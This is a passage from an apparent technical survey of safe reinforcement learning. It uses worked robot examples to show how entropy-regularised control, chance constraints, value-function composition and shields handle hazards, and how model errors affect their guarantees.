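When outcomes are random, the zero depends on an assumption that few real systems satisfy. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the controller in a linearly solvable problem directly picks the probabilities of the next states instead of picking an action. Todorov writes that the agent can "reshape the dynamics in any way it wishes", subject to a KL cost. The only limit is that it cannot reach states that the passive dynamics could never reach. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (2012), Dvijotham and Todorov say the method's key restriction is that noise and controls must be interchangeable, meaning that the controller can bring about exactly the outcomes that could happen by chance.

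Todorov illustrates this with a coin for which heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive dynamics are a fair toss. The best controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time. If heads had an infinite cost, the controller would make the coin always land on tails, for a KL cost of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This assumes the controller can set the probability of each outcome directly, whereas someone with a real coin can only decide whether to toss it.

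A slip on a wet floor is like the real coin. In a linearly solvable model of the short way, the passive dynamics contain a 5% chance of a fall. To remove it, the controller moves all the probability to the outcome in which the robot stays upright, and pays

ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. At τ = 1 this equals the cost of a twentieth of a step. The robot would walk all three legs the short way for a total cost of about 3.15, and the model would show no falls at all. A real robot on the same route falls in 14.26% of runs, because the floor remains as slippery as before.

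The penalty for removing the fall from the model hardly reflects the danger. At τ = 1, it is smaller than the benefit of the two steps saved by the short way, as long as the chance of a fall is below about 86%. The infinite penalty for falling applies only to falls that occur in the model, and the controller has already removed them there.

A shield removes a state if every action there could go wrong, whereas desirability is zero only if no favourable outcome is possible. In the letter robot example, the removal algorithm struck out the lower ramp because every action there could end in the stairwell. In the linearly solvable version, the lower ramp keeps a positive desirability because chance could also carry the robot upwards, and the controller selects that outcome. The upper ramp and the shortcut also keep positive desirabilities.

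The premise holds when all the randomness comes from the policy. Dvijotham and Todorov show that linearly solvable problems are equivalent to problems with deterministic effects, a random policy and an entropy bonus. In these problems the controller does choose the probabilities, because each next state corresponds to an action it can choose. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* also starts from environments such as mazes, with one action for each possible next state, and later extends the method to random transitions.

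Todorov handles ordinary actions with random effects by choosing the state costs and passive dynamics so that every ordinary action has the right total cost. He then solves the linear problem and replaces each optimal choice with the ordinary action whose probabilities are closest. In a machine-repair problem, the resulting policy performed only 0.9% worse than the optimum. But he had no error bounds, and the replacement step can reintroduce the risk of slipping. If the linear solution is to take the short way without a fall, the closest available action may well be the short way with one. An average loss of 0.9% would be acceptable in a repair budget, but it doesn't limit the probability of a forbidden outcome.

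### A wall in continuous time

Linearly solvable problems also exist in continuous time, where a robot drifts under constant small disturbances and the controller pushes against them. The controller has less freedom here. Todorov points out that over a short interval it can shift the distribution of the noise but cannot change its shape. The optimal push is

u* = (σ²/z) · Bᵀ · ∂z/∂x

where σ is the strength of the noise and B describes how the controls act on the state. If touching a wall has infinite cost, z is zero at the wall and grows roughly in proportion to the distance d from it. Close to the wall, the formula then gives a push of about σ²/d, directed away from it.

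With σ² = 0.01 square metres per second, a robot 10 centimetres from the wall has to move away at 0.1 metres per second. At 1 centimetre it needs 1 metre per second, and at 1 millimetre it needs 10. A robot that could always supply this speed would never touch the wall, so the infinite penalty works in principle. But the required speed grows without limit, and every motor has a maximum. However high that maximum is, the noise has some chance of carrying the robot into the wall.

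Continuous time therefore no longer requires the impossible power to edit the slip, but it requires unlimited force, which is also impossible. In either case, an absolute constraint that holds in the equations can fail in the machine. A designer can avoid the need for unlimited force by accepting some risk and giving the wall a finite penalty, but must then find the penalty that produces the intended risk.

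### Finding the penalty for a risk bound

Without entropy, raising the penalty changes the risk only in jumps, because the delivery robot has four possible plans and switches from one to the next.

| Penalty for a fall | Legs walked the short way | Risk over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | All three | 14.26% |
| Between 40 and 43 | The first two | 9.75% |
| Between 43 and 46 | The first | 5% |
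| Above 46 | None | 0% |

The best policy under a 10% risk bound, which takes two short legs and then randomises, is optimal for the penalized reward only at a penalty of exactly 40. At that penalty, both options for the last leg have the same value, so every policy that starts with two short legs is also optimal, including the one with a risk of 14.26%. A learning algorithm could return any of them. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues give an example where, at the only penalty that fits the bound, a policy that always fails scores as well as one that never fails. They conclude that penalties alone are a poor fit for tasks that allow some risk.

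An entropy bonus removes the ties, because each penalty then has only one optimal soft policy, and that policy's risk changes smoothly with the penalty. The small probability it gives every action made an absolute constraint impossible but is useful here. At τ = 1, a penalty of 26 gives the delivery robot a risk of just under 10% over the run and an expected return of about −4.70, compared with −4.56 for the best policy under the bound.

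*Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots that move under continuous noise. Its chance constraint, or risk bound, requires the probability that the robot leaves a safe region before a final time to be at most Δ. The robot receives a penalty η, the multiplier, when it reaches the boundary. The run ends at that moment, so the penalty applies at most once, and its expected value is exactly η times the probability of leaving. Many earlier methods instead added up the risks at separate moments, which overestimates the total risk and makes the robot too cautious.

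For a fixed η, this is an ordinary soft control problem with λ as the temperature and the value exp(−η/λ) at the boundary instead of zero. The researchers solve it with path integral control, which simulates many random paths of the uncontrolled robot and weights each path by exp(−cost/λ). The weighted paths give the best control input. The failure probability of the optimal policy is the weighted share of paths that leave the region, so it can be computed without constructing the policy first. Suppose half of the uncontrolled paths leave the region and all paths cost the same apart from η. The weighted share is then 10% when η is 2.2λ, and one in a million when η is 13.8λ.

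The search for the right multiplier, called dual ascent, repeats one update:

η ← η + step size × (failure probability − Δ)

The algorithm raises the boundary penalty η if the robot fails more often than the risk bound allows, and lowers it if the robot fails less often. It first tries η = 0 and stops there if the robot already meets the bound. An earlier version, *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2022), treated η as a fixed setting and left its exact relation to the risk bound for future work.

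The 2025 paper supplies the missing relation in a theorem of strong duality. It states that for some finite η, the policy that is best with the boundary cost is also the best policy under the risk bound. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The noise enters the system through the same channels as the controls, and pushing costs less in directions where the noise is stronger. This makes the equation linear and the optimal policy unique.
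- Some policy has a risk strictly below Δ.
- The failure probability changes continuously as η changes. Patil and colleagues conjecture that this holds under mild conditions but have not proved it.

Continuity rules out jumps like the one from 9.75% to 14.26% in the delivery example, where dual ascent could alternate between the two values forever without reaching 10%. The first assumption excludes more real systems. Noise in a car's throttle and steering satisfies it because the driver can counteract that noise directly, but a gust that pushes the car sideways does not. Patil and colleagues say that matching the costs is the easier part, because designers can adjust the other costs to compensate, and that the restriction on where noise enters is more serious. Their formulation also does not limit the size of the control input.

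In the first simulation, a point robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle or the outer boundary. With η = 0.05, the computed controls pushed it towards the obstacle or the boundary from most of the safe region. A crash ended the run and stopped the running costs, so crashing gave a lower total cost than finishing, just as a fall slightly raises the delivery robot's return. With η = 0.13, the controls pushed the robot strongly away from the edges and towards the target. A stricter risk bound led to a higher multiplier and fewer failures, as expected from theory. The method gave similar results to a conventional solver that computes the solution on a grid, though with more numerical noise.

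The second simulation used a car with five state variables, too many for the grid solver. Computing one control input from 100,000 simulated paths took 0.48 seconds in unoptimized code, compared with 0.04 seconds for the point robot. The uncontrolled system was stable in all the examples. The algorithm stopped when the estimated failure probability was within one percentage point of the bound. That tolerance is reasonable for a bound of 10%, but it would be ten times the permitted risk for a bound of 0.1%.

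### Exits between time steps

Dual ascent can only be as accurate as its estimate of the failure probability. A simulation checks each path only at separate moments, so a path can leave the safe region and return between two checks and still be counted as safe. Suppose a robot drifts with σ² = 0.01 square metres per second, and the simulation checks its position every hundredth of a second. If the robot is 1 centimetre from a flat wall at two successive checks, the chance that it touched the wall in between is e⁻² ≈ 13.5%. An estimate that misses such contacts is too low, so dual ascent can settle on a multiplier that is too small.

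Modali and Tanaka (2026), in *Higher-Order Approximation of Exit Functionals in Sampling-Based Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, measured how much this matters. The usual simulation method moves forward in equal steps, and its average error in the exit time shrinks only with the square root of the step length, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. Modali and Tanaka used adaptive methods that take much shorter steps near the boundary and model the effect of the noise more precisely. With the simpler of these, the error shrinks almost in proportion to the step length.

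They tested both kinds of simulation in a controller for a small wheeled robot that had to pass between two obstacles, with a risk bound of 10%. Each result comes from 1,000 episodes.

| Robot model | Violations with equal steps | Violations with adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise acts on the motion directly | 13.4% | 10.5% |
| Noise acts on the motor commands | 13.0% | 10.0% |

With 1,000 episodes, a true rate of 10% would usually produce a measured rate between about 8% and 12%. The adaptive results are therefore consistent with the bound, while the equal-step results clearly exceeded it. The proofs behind the adaptive methods require smooth boundaries and noise that acts on every part of the state. Neither condition held in this test, so the improvement is shown only by experiment. The controller also still needs strong duality, which Patil and colleagues derived from an unproved continuity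 assumption.

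## What happens to avoidance when soft value functions are composed

Even a large finite penalty leaves some risk of a fall, and composing value functions can weaken the penalty. How much it weakens depends on the formula used to combine them.

For example, on the last delivery leg at τ = 1, one value function includes a penalty of 100 for a fall, so the short way is worth −6 and the long way −3. Another comes from a task that ignores falls, where the short way is worth −1 and the long way −3. The table compares three methods of combining them.

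| Value function | Short way | Long way | Short way taken | Chance of a fall on the leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty, alone | −6 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| Ignoring falls, alone | −1 | −3 | 88% | 4.4% |
| Equal mixture of exponentiated values | −1.69 | −3 | 79% | 3.9% |
| Average | −3.5 | −3 | 38% | 1.9% |
| Minimum | −6 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.24% |

### Mixing desirabilities

The mixture rule comes from Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, also from 2009. It applies to linearly solvable problems that share their passive dynamics, running cost and end states, and differ only in the final cost f that the system pays on reaching an end state. The engineer picks weights wₖ and defines a new task with the final cost

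f = −log Σ wₖ · exp(−fₖ)

This makes the new task's desirability at each end state the weighted sum of the components' desirabilities. Since desirability satisfies a linear equation, the same sum gives the exact desirability in every other state.

Suppose one component gives a pit an infinite final cost and the other gives it a cost of zero. Their desirabilities at the pit are 0 and 1. With equal weights, the composite desirability is 0.5, which reduces the infinite penalty to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Reducing the weight of the component that ignores the pit to 1% raises the penalty to 4.6, and reducing it to one in a million raises it to 13.8. Finite penalties shrink in the same way. With equal weights, penalties of 100 and 50 combine to 50.69, close to the smaller one.

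*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) explains that the mixture expresses "or", meaning that the robot should move to the target or avoid the obstacle. A robot that reaches the target has already met that condition, so it has little reason to avoid the obstacle too. Safety requires it to do both.

The resulting controller is a mixture of the component controllers, in which each has the weight

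mₖ = wₖzₖ / Σ wⱼzⱼ

A component therefore gets less weight where its desirability is low, and an avoidance component's desirability is lowest next to the hazard. Suppose the uncontrolled robot has a 90% chance of sliding into the pit and otherwise reaches an exit that carries no penalty. Leaving out the running cost, the avoidance component's desirability is 0.1 and the other component's is 1. The avoidance controller then gets a weight of only 9%, and the robot ends up in the pit 82% of the time.

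The composed policy is sure to avoid the pit only if every component with a positive weight gives the pit zero desirability, because only then is the weighted sum also zero. The natural place to encode the hazard is the running cost, which the components must share anyway. But avoidance is then part of every skill rather than a separate one, so an engineer who learns of a new pit has to solve every component again.

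*Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2021) builds safety into each component in this way. It mixes drone controllers that each satisfy a control barrier function condition. At any state, this condition is linear in the control input, so if all the components satisfy the same condition, a weighted average of their inputs does too. The method still passes the mixed input through a safety filter.

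Approximation can also introduce errors near hazards. Todorov tested whether a few components could cover a family of tasks, using a problem with 24,520 interior states and 4,163 boundary states. With 70 components, the approximate desirability was close to the exact one almost everywhere, but it was negative in some places near the boundary, so the cost there was undefined. Walls and cliffs are often modelled as boundaries, so these errors can occur where accuracy matters most.

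The soft Q-value version of the formula, by van Niekerk and colleagues, is not exact on the delivery leg, where outcomes are random. The composite task has a fall penalty of 0.69, so its optimal policy takes the short way 88% of the time, almost as often as if falls had no penalty. The formula gives 79%, which errs on the side of caution. With equal weights the composite penalty is τ ln 2, so it shrinks as the temperature falls, to about 0.07 at τ = 0.1. Van Niekerk and colleagues prove that the weights have no effect in the limit of zero temperature, so even a very large weight on the avoidance component would not help there.

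### Averaging soft value functions

To get "and", Haarnoja and colleagues average the soft Q-values:

Q = ½(Q₁ + Q₂)

Averaging the soft value functions approximates the value function for the averaged reward. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) notes that the resulting policy is proportional to a product of the component policies. If one component gives an action zero probability, the composed policy does too. An infinite penalty therefore remains infinite after averaging, whereas the mixture reduces it to less than one point.

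Composition weakens finite penalties. Averaging the two delivery components cuts the fall penalty from 100 to 50, and the robot then takes the short way 38% of the time instead of 4.7%. Each further task that ignores falls weakens the penalty more. The robot takes the short way 58% of the time with two tasks that ignore falls, and 82% with nine. The engineer can compensate by multiplying the penalty by the number of components, which gives 1,000 for ten components, but this requires knowing in advance how many tasks someone will combine.

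Over several steps there is another source of error. Each component's value assumes that the robot will follow that component's own best policy from then on, and the robot can't follow two different policies at once. The average is therefore never below the true value Q* of the averaged task. Haarnoja and colleagues also prove a lower limit:

Q ≥ Q* ≥ Q − C

Here C adds up the Rényi divergence between the two component policies along the future course where they disagree most. This divergence measures how little the policies overlap. A second theorem limits how much value the combined policy can lose. Both results hold when transitions are random.

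The bounds are useful only if the policies overlap. The divergence between two different deterministic policies is infinite, so Haarnoja and colleagues expect policies with high entropy to combine better. But raising the temperature to increase entropy also makes unsafe actions more likely for a given penalty. The theorems also bound lost value, not risk. When the averaged penalty is 50, a loss of one point could mean that the chance of a fall rises by 2 percentage points. Haarnoja and colleagues call the bound on the policy's loss "likely quite loose".

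Their experiments show that averaging can work well when the skills are compatible. They trained a simulated arm to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and, separately, to a given vertical position. The combined policies left the cylinder 0.09 to 0.15 units from the target point on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained on the combined task.

They then trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and to avoid a fixed obstacle. They ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place.

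| Policy | Successful stacks | Behaviour at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance alone | 0% | Brought the block close to the target |
| Stacking alone | 30% | Collided every time |
| Combined | 100% | Avoided it |

This is good evidence that an avoidance skill can carry over to another task, but weak evidence about rare collisions. A robot that collided in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision. The avoidance policy was also rewarded for moving towards the target block, so the two skills already shared much of the route.

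### Correcting the average

Hunt and colleagues call plain averaging "compositional optimism" because it assumes that the agent can collect the best returns of both tasks at the same time. This assumption fails in the cell between the furnace and the stairwell. If each hazard carries a penalty of 100 in its own component, both components assign a value of about zero to entering the cell, and so does their average. Once inside, however, the robot must run into one hazard or the other, at an averaged penalty of 50.

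Hunt and colleagues learn a correction term that adds up the disagreement between the two policies in future states, and subtract it from the average. At τ = 1, the correction for entering the cell is about 49.3. Subtracting it gives the exact soft value of −49.3 (the penalty of 50, reduced by an entropy bonus of 0.69 for the choice between the two ways out). In principle, the corrected value is optimal for any weighted average of two rewards, even with random transitions.

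The correction was tested on tasks designed to make plain averaging fail. Each component task gives a reward of 1 at its own target and 0.75 at a target that both tasks share. The averaged task therefore gives 0.5 at either separate target and 0.75 at the shared one, although neither component policy aims for the shared target. In simulations of a point mass, a robot arm, a jumping ball and a walking "ant", plain averaging performed poorly, while the corrected policies mostly found the shared target. The correction requires additional learning and is much harder to estimate with more than two tasks.

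Even a perfect correction would not restore the diluted penalty. On the last delivery leg, the policies have no later choices to disagree on, so the correction is zero and the robot still takes the short way 38% of the time. This is the optimal soft policy for a task in which the penalty for a fall is 50 points.

### Minimum, maximum and negation

The minimum avoids dilution because it keeps the lower of the two values for each action. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) uses the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and a subtraction for "not". The method has no temperature, so the agent always takes the action with the highest value, which on the delivery leg would be the long way.

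Ordinary value functions are not enough to combine tasks logically because each reflects only the best goal for its own task. If two tasks share a distant goal but each also has a nearer one, neither value function shows how to reach the shared goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore learn a value Q(s, g, a) for every goal g, with a very large penalty for ending at any other goal. The agent combines these values and picks the action with the highest value over all goals. From two base tasks, such as "end in a top room" and "end in a left room" in a four-room building, it can solve all 16 logical combinations without further training.

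The method is exact if transitions are deterministic and the tasks differ only in their rewards at the end states. All tasks then share the same best route to each goal, so their values for that goal differ only in the final reward. Taking the minimum therefore selects the lower final reward.

If the tasks also differ in other rewards, taking the minimum can eliminate avoidance altogether. Suppose the delivery task that ignores falls subtracts five points per step instead of one, so that the short way has a value of −5 and the long way −15. Their values in the avoidance task are −6 and −3, so the minimum is −6 for the short way and −15 for the long way. The robot takes the short way, because the value of the long way now comes entirely from the task that ignores falls.

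The minimum can also be too optimistic. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that in ordinary reinforcement learning the minimum of the component values is only an upper bound on the value of the "and" task. In the hall outside the cell, entering has a value of about zero under both components, so the minimum is also about zero, even though every way out of the cell ends in an accident.

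Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested what happens when their assumptions fail. They gave the four-room agent extra rewards along the way, let the tasks end in different states, and sometimes made the agent slip in a random direction. Over 100,000 episodes per setting, the returns stayed at or close to the optimum for most tasks. This supports using the method for navigation in slightly random worlds. But an average return can stay high despite rare accidents, and the test contained no areas the agent had to avoid.

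In this algebra, "not" applies only to where the agent ends up. A robot told to finish in the workshop and not in the laboratory may drive through the laboratory on its way.

### A hierarchy of penalties

*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) extends the algebra to cover the path an agent takes as well as the goal it reaches. It ranks bad events and treats each rank as C times as bad as the one below it. The table uses a step cost of 0.1 and C = 100.

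| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 |
| Passing through a region other than the goal | 10 |
| Passing through a region the task says to avoid | 1,000 |
| Finishing in a region that does not satisfy the task | 1,000 |
| Finishing anywhere except the goal g that the value refers to | 100,000 |

C must be at least the number of steps in the longest detour the robot might need. The robot then loses at most 10 points on a detour of up to 100 steps, so it never enters an unwanted region just to save time. The learner usually does not know the right value of C in advance, so Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating it or choosing a very large number.

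A minimum-violation policy reaches its goal while passing through as few other regions as possible, and treats all those regions as equally bad. A policy with prioritized safety avoids certain regions even if this means passing through more of the others. Suppose the direct route to the workshop crosses the laboratory, and the only other route crosses an office and a canteen. A minimum-violation policy crosses the laboratory because that is only one region. Under prioritized safety, a robot with the task "workshop and not laboratory" goes through the office and the canteen.

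Minimum-violation safety is easier to compose than prioritized safety because the subtraction formula for "not" still works in a world with discrete actions. Prioritized safety requires the engineer to train each "avoid" task separately before combining it with other tasks.

Neither minimum-violation policies nor prioritized safety enforces a hard constraint. A minimum-violation policy will enter any region if it has no better route. Prioritized safety is stricter, but its penalties are also finite. Crossing the laboratory carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the same as finishing in the wrong place. If every route to the workshop crosses the laboratory, the reward for arriving can therefore make crossing it the better choice.

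The proofs assume deterministic transitions and exactly optimal values for every component. Leahy and colleagues say that the first assumption "can easily be relaxed in practice", but random transitions undermine the ranking. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 points is an average loss of 0.1 points, the same as the loss from taking one step. The robot would therefore accept any smaller risk of entering the laboratory to save one step. To preserve the ranking, C would have to grow as the chance of a slip shrinks.

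### Endless loops

Combining several "avoid" tasks can leave a robot moving back and forth forever, which Leahy and colleagues call chattering. Suppose a robot at a junction must reach the workshop while avoiding both the laboratory and the archive, whose doors open directly onto the junction. The routes through the laboratory and the archive each have ten ordinary steps. A third route, down a corridor and through the canteen, has twenty.

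The best route is through the archive under the "avoid the laboratory" component and through the laboratory under the "avoid the archive" component, and each loses 11 points. The canteen route loses 12 points, so it isn't the best under either component. The table shows the values before the reward for arriving is added.

| Position and action | Avoid the laboratory | Avoid the archive | Minimum |
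|---|---|---|---|
| Junction: enter the laboratory | −1,001 | −11 | −1,001 |
| Junction: enter the archive | −11 | −1,001 | −1,001 |
| Junction: step into the corridor | −11.2 | −11.2 | −11.2 |
| Corridor: go on | −11.3 | −11.3 | −11.3 |
| Corridor: turn back | −11.1 | −11.1 | −11.1 |

Under the combined values, the robot enters the corridor because each component forbids one of the two doors. Once it is there, each component assigns a higher value to turning back towards a different door. The robot returns to the junction, where the combined values again rule out both doors, and steps back into the corridor. It stays out of both rooms but never reaches its goal, although the canteen route is open.

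The combined task needs a route that neither component's value function stores. A value function records only the value of the best continuation after each action, so the value of stepping into the corridor is based on stepping out and back, not on taking the canteen route.

Leahy and colleagues offer two remedies. The engineer can train "avoid the laboratory and the archive" as a single task and use only one "avoid" component at a time. This works if the engineer knows in advance which combinations users will request. Alternatively, the agent can learn extra values for routes that pass through certain permitted regions. These values can be combined freely, but covering every possible set of permitted regions makes the value table 2ⁿ times as large for n regions, or 1,024 times as large for ten.

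They demonstrated both kinds of safety in a grid world with exact values and in a game with image input. In a physics simulation with continuous movement, they demonstrated only the minimum-violation kind, because their theorem for continuous actions does not cover prioritized safety. In the grid world, combinations of "avoid" tasks often worked without loops, even without either remedy. For the game and the simulation, they picked the best learned policies from four training runs and showed example routes. These examples show that the method can produce the intended behaviour, but not how often it fails.

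The penalties also made training harder. In the image-based game, the agent first learned to reach objects without penalties, then trained with penalties on random layouts, and finally trained on layouts with closely spaced objects.

### When transitions are random

Random transitions cause a problem for the Boolean method even without hazards. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the post room or the workshop with equal probability, while a long corridor lets it reliably reach whichever one it chooses. For the task "post room or workshop", the lift always succeeds. But the lift's value for each goal alone includes a 50% chance of the very large penalty for ending at the wrong goal. The maximum of these two values is still very low, so the combined policy takes the corridor.

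The best action here depends on the whole set of acceptable goals, so each set may need its own policy, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found. They also report that an earlier extension of the algebra to random environments guarantees only that the result is within some distance of the optimum. As with averaging, that guarantee on value does not by itself limit the risk of a forbidden outcome.

Composition can be made exact with more learning. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a correction for any rule that combines soft value functions, including in stochastic environments. The agent applies the rule to the old values, then learns the difference between the result and the true value as a new task with its own reward. This can reuse what the agent already knows, but the combination no longer works immediately,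 because the agent has to solve another learning problem for each new task. The corrected value is also exact only for the combined reward, so if the rule has diluted the penalty in that reward, the penalty stays diluted.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids dilution by ranking the tasks instead of blending their rewards. The agent first learns the most important task without restrictions. For each less important task, it may then use only actions whose values for all the more important tasks are within a set tolerance of the best available. On the delivery leg, the short way's avoidance value is three points below the long way's, so any tolerance under three points blocks the short way, however large the delivery reward is. The agent has to adapt the delivery skill to the remaining actions, but it can reuse its earlier experience to do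 so. This works much like a pre-shield, except that the allowed actions come from a learned value function instead of an analysed safety model. If the agent underestimates the chance of a fall on the short way as 1%, it values the short way at −2 and the long way at −3, so the filter allows the short way.

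## Which guarantees survive an error in the model

Underestimating the chance of a fall is one of four errors that can undermine a safety method. A model can also omit a transition, such as a slip that nobody thought of. A state can have the wrong label, for example when a map shows an open stairwell as floor. A learned value can be wrong even if the environment behaves as expected, because the agent has had too little training. The table shows how each error affects shields and soft policies.

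| Error | Zero-risk shield | Shield with a risk bound | Soft policy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | No effect | Risk can exceed the bound | Odds of unsafe actions change |
| Missing transition | Guarantee lost | Guarantee lost | Penalty has no effect on that route |
| Wrong state label | Guarantee lost | Guarantee lost | Agent pays no penalty there |
| Wrong learned value | No effect on safety | No effect on safety | Odds of unsafe actions change |

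### Wrong probabilities

A zero-risk shield needs only the list of possible outcomes, but a shield with a risk bound also needs their probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot's shield has a risk bound of 10%, and the model estimates a 5% chance of a fall on each short leg when the chance is really 7%. The shield lets the robot take two short legs and occasionally a third, and the robot then falls in up to 13.8% of runs. Small errors also add up over long runs, so if the model understates the risk by 0.1 percentage points at every step, the risk over 100 steps can be almost 10 percentage points higher than predicted.

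A soft policy depends on the gap between the values of its actions:

P(short) / P(long) = exp((Q(short) − Q(long))/τ)

An error in this gap multiplies the odds by up to exp(error/τ), so an error of 3 at τ = 1 can change them by a factor of 20. On the last delivery leg, with a penalty of 100 for a fall, the long way is worth three points more than the short way, and the odds of taking the short way are 1 to 20. If the agent estimates the short way's chance of a fall at 2% when it is really 5%, it values both ways equally and takes each half the time, which raises the real chance of a fall on that leg from 0.24% to 2.5%.

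The same error changes the odds by a factor of about 400 at a temperature of τ = 0.5, but only 2.7 at τ = 3. A higher temperature therefore makes the policy less sensitive to errors, although it also makes unsafe actions more likely to begin with.

Large penalties magnify errors in estimated probabilities. At τ = 1 and a penalty of 316, the agent takes the short way once in a million legs. If it underestimates the chance of a fall as 2.5%, it takes the short way about once in 370 legs. An engineer who suspects an error of this size can restore the original odds by doubling the penalty.

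A policy that always takes its most likely action is unaffected by small errors in the model but can fail completely after a larger one. With a penalty of 100, it takes the long way if the estimated chance of a fall is above 2%, and the short way every time if the estimate is below that.

### Missing transitions and wrong labels

Suppose the letter robot's safety model omits the skid from the shortcut onto the ramp. In the model, the shortcut leads only to the post room, so the shield allows it. If the robot skids, it lands on the upper ramp, where the shield has no safe action to allow. The risk depends on how often the robot skids. If it takes the shortcut ten times a day and skids once in 10,000 trips, it has a 31% chance of skidding onto the ramp at least once in a year.

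An avoidance term fails in the same way. A value function multiplies the penalty by the probability of the fall, so if the model sets that probability to zero, the penalty has no effect, however large it is. An agent trained in a simulator that leaves out the skid never discovers it, and an agent trained in the real building discovers it only by skidding, which takes 10,000 trips on average.

Engineers can protect a zero-risk shield from errors in its model by including every transition they consider possible, since extra transitions only make the shield stricter. This is harder for a value function, because they must also choose a probability for each doubtful transition.

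Wrong labels affect both methods because both use the labels to identify forbidden states. If the map shows the stairwell as floor, the removal algorithm starts with no forbidden states and removes nothing, so the shield allows every action. A reward computed from the same map contains no penalty for entering the stairwell.

Labels can also be wrong only some of the time. Suppose the delivery robot's camera confuses the short and long ways on 2% of legs. A zero-risk shield then sends the robot the short way on those legs, which raises the chance of a fall over three legs from zero to 0.3%. With the same camera, the soft policy's chance of a fall on the last leg rises from 0.24% to 0.33%.

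### Wrong learned values

A shield computed from a model does not use the policy's learned values, so its guarantee holds even for a policy that has learned nothing. A soft policy lacks this protection because an error in its values changes the odds of its actions, just as a wrong probability would. Such errors are hard to find near a hazard, since an agent that avoids the hazard collects little data there.

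Composing value functions does not enlarge the errors in them. If every component value is within one point of the truth, a weighted average, a minimum or a mixture of desirabilities is within one point of the result from exact values. But composition can shrink a safer action's lead in value over a riskier one. When the delivery robot averages its avoidance values with those of a task that ignores falls, the long way is only half a point ahead. If the avoidance value of the short way is three points too high, the average is 1.5 points too high, and the robot takes the short way 73% of the time instead of 38%.

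### Replacing probabilities with intervals

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities but can often estimate them from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimate with an interval and applies the risk-budget method to the worst case. The procedure tries each action in each state many times, counts the outcomes, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of probabilities consistent with such a count.

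Suppose the robot tries the short way 1,000 times and falls 50 times. The estimated chance of a fall is 5%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. A robust shield with a 10% bound uses the upper end, 6.5%. After one short leg, the remaining risk budget is about 3.7%, so the robot may take a second short leg only about 57% of the time. If the real chance of a fall is 5%, the robot falls in 7.7% of runs, so the shield is stricter than necessary. If the real chance is 6.5%, the risk is exactly 10%, whereas a shield that used the 5% estimate would allow a risk of 12.9%.

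For larger problems, the method needs an upper bound β(s) on the risk from every state. It uses a worst-case version of the Bellman operator, the calculation that derives a state's value from the values of its possible successors:

(Bβ)(s) = min over a of [ max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · β(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains every probability distribution that fits the intervals. The maximum gives the most dangerous successors as much probability as the intervals permit, and the minimum selects the safest action under that assumption. The result is always 1 in forbidden states. If applying the operator does not raise β in any state, β is an upper bound on the risk under the safest policy. The method works if β in the starting state is no higher than the risk bound.

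The policy declares its budgets as it would with known probabilities, but the shield accepts them only if their average stays within the current budget under every distribution in 𝒫(s, a).

The soundness theorem states that every policy used with this shield meets the risk bound if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. The proof is the same as for exact probabilities, because the average budget cannot rise under any distribution within the intervals. The guarantee also holds if the probabilities change at each step depending on what has happened so far, so it covers a floor that gets more slippery during the day, as long as the chance of a slip stays within its interval.

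The theorem covers only errors in the transition probabilities. The shield still needs correct state labels. If the stairwell is in the wrong place on the map, more data on slipping will not reveal the error.

### How much data a guarantee needs

If N trials produce no falls, the upper end u of the interval satisfies

(1 − u)^N = ε/2

where ε is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true probability. The formula uses ε/2 because the interval can miss on either side. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a fall is below 0.1%, the engineer needs

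ln(0.025) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,700

trials without a fall. If one fall occurs, the number rises to about 5,600.

A shield relies on many intervals at once. The simplest way to have 95% confidence that all of them are correct is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them. With 1,000 transitions, ε drops to 0.005%, and the engineer needs about 10,600 trials without a fall for the same 0.1% limit. If each action has two possible outcomes, the 1,000 transitions belong to 500 state-action pairs, which require about 5.3 million trials in total.

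The number of trials needed for each action grows with the logarithm of the number of transitions, so a larger model raises it only slightly. Certifying a lower probability takes many more trials. The engineer needs 3.7 million trials to show that a single transition has a probability below one in a million.

The guarantee also holds only at the chosen confidence level. With a risk bound of 0.1% and 95% confidence, up to one dataset in twenty can produce a shield that allows more risk than the bound. Higher confidence requires relatively few extra trials. For a single interval, raising it from 95% to 99.999% increases the number of trials from about 3,700 to about 12,200.

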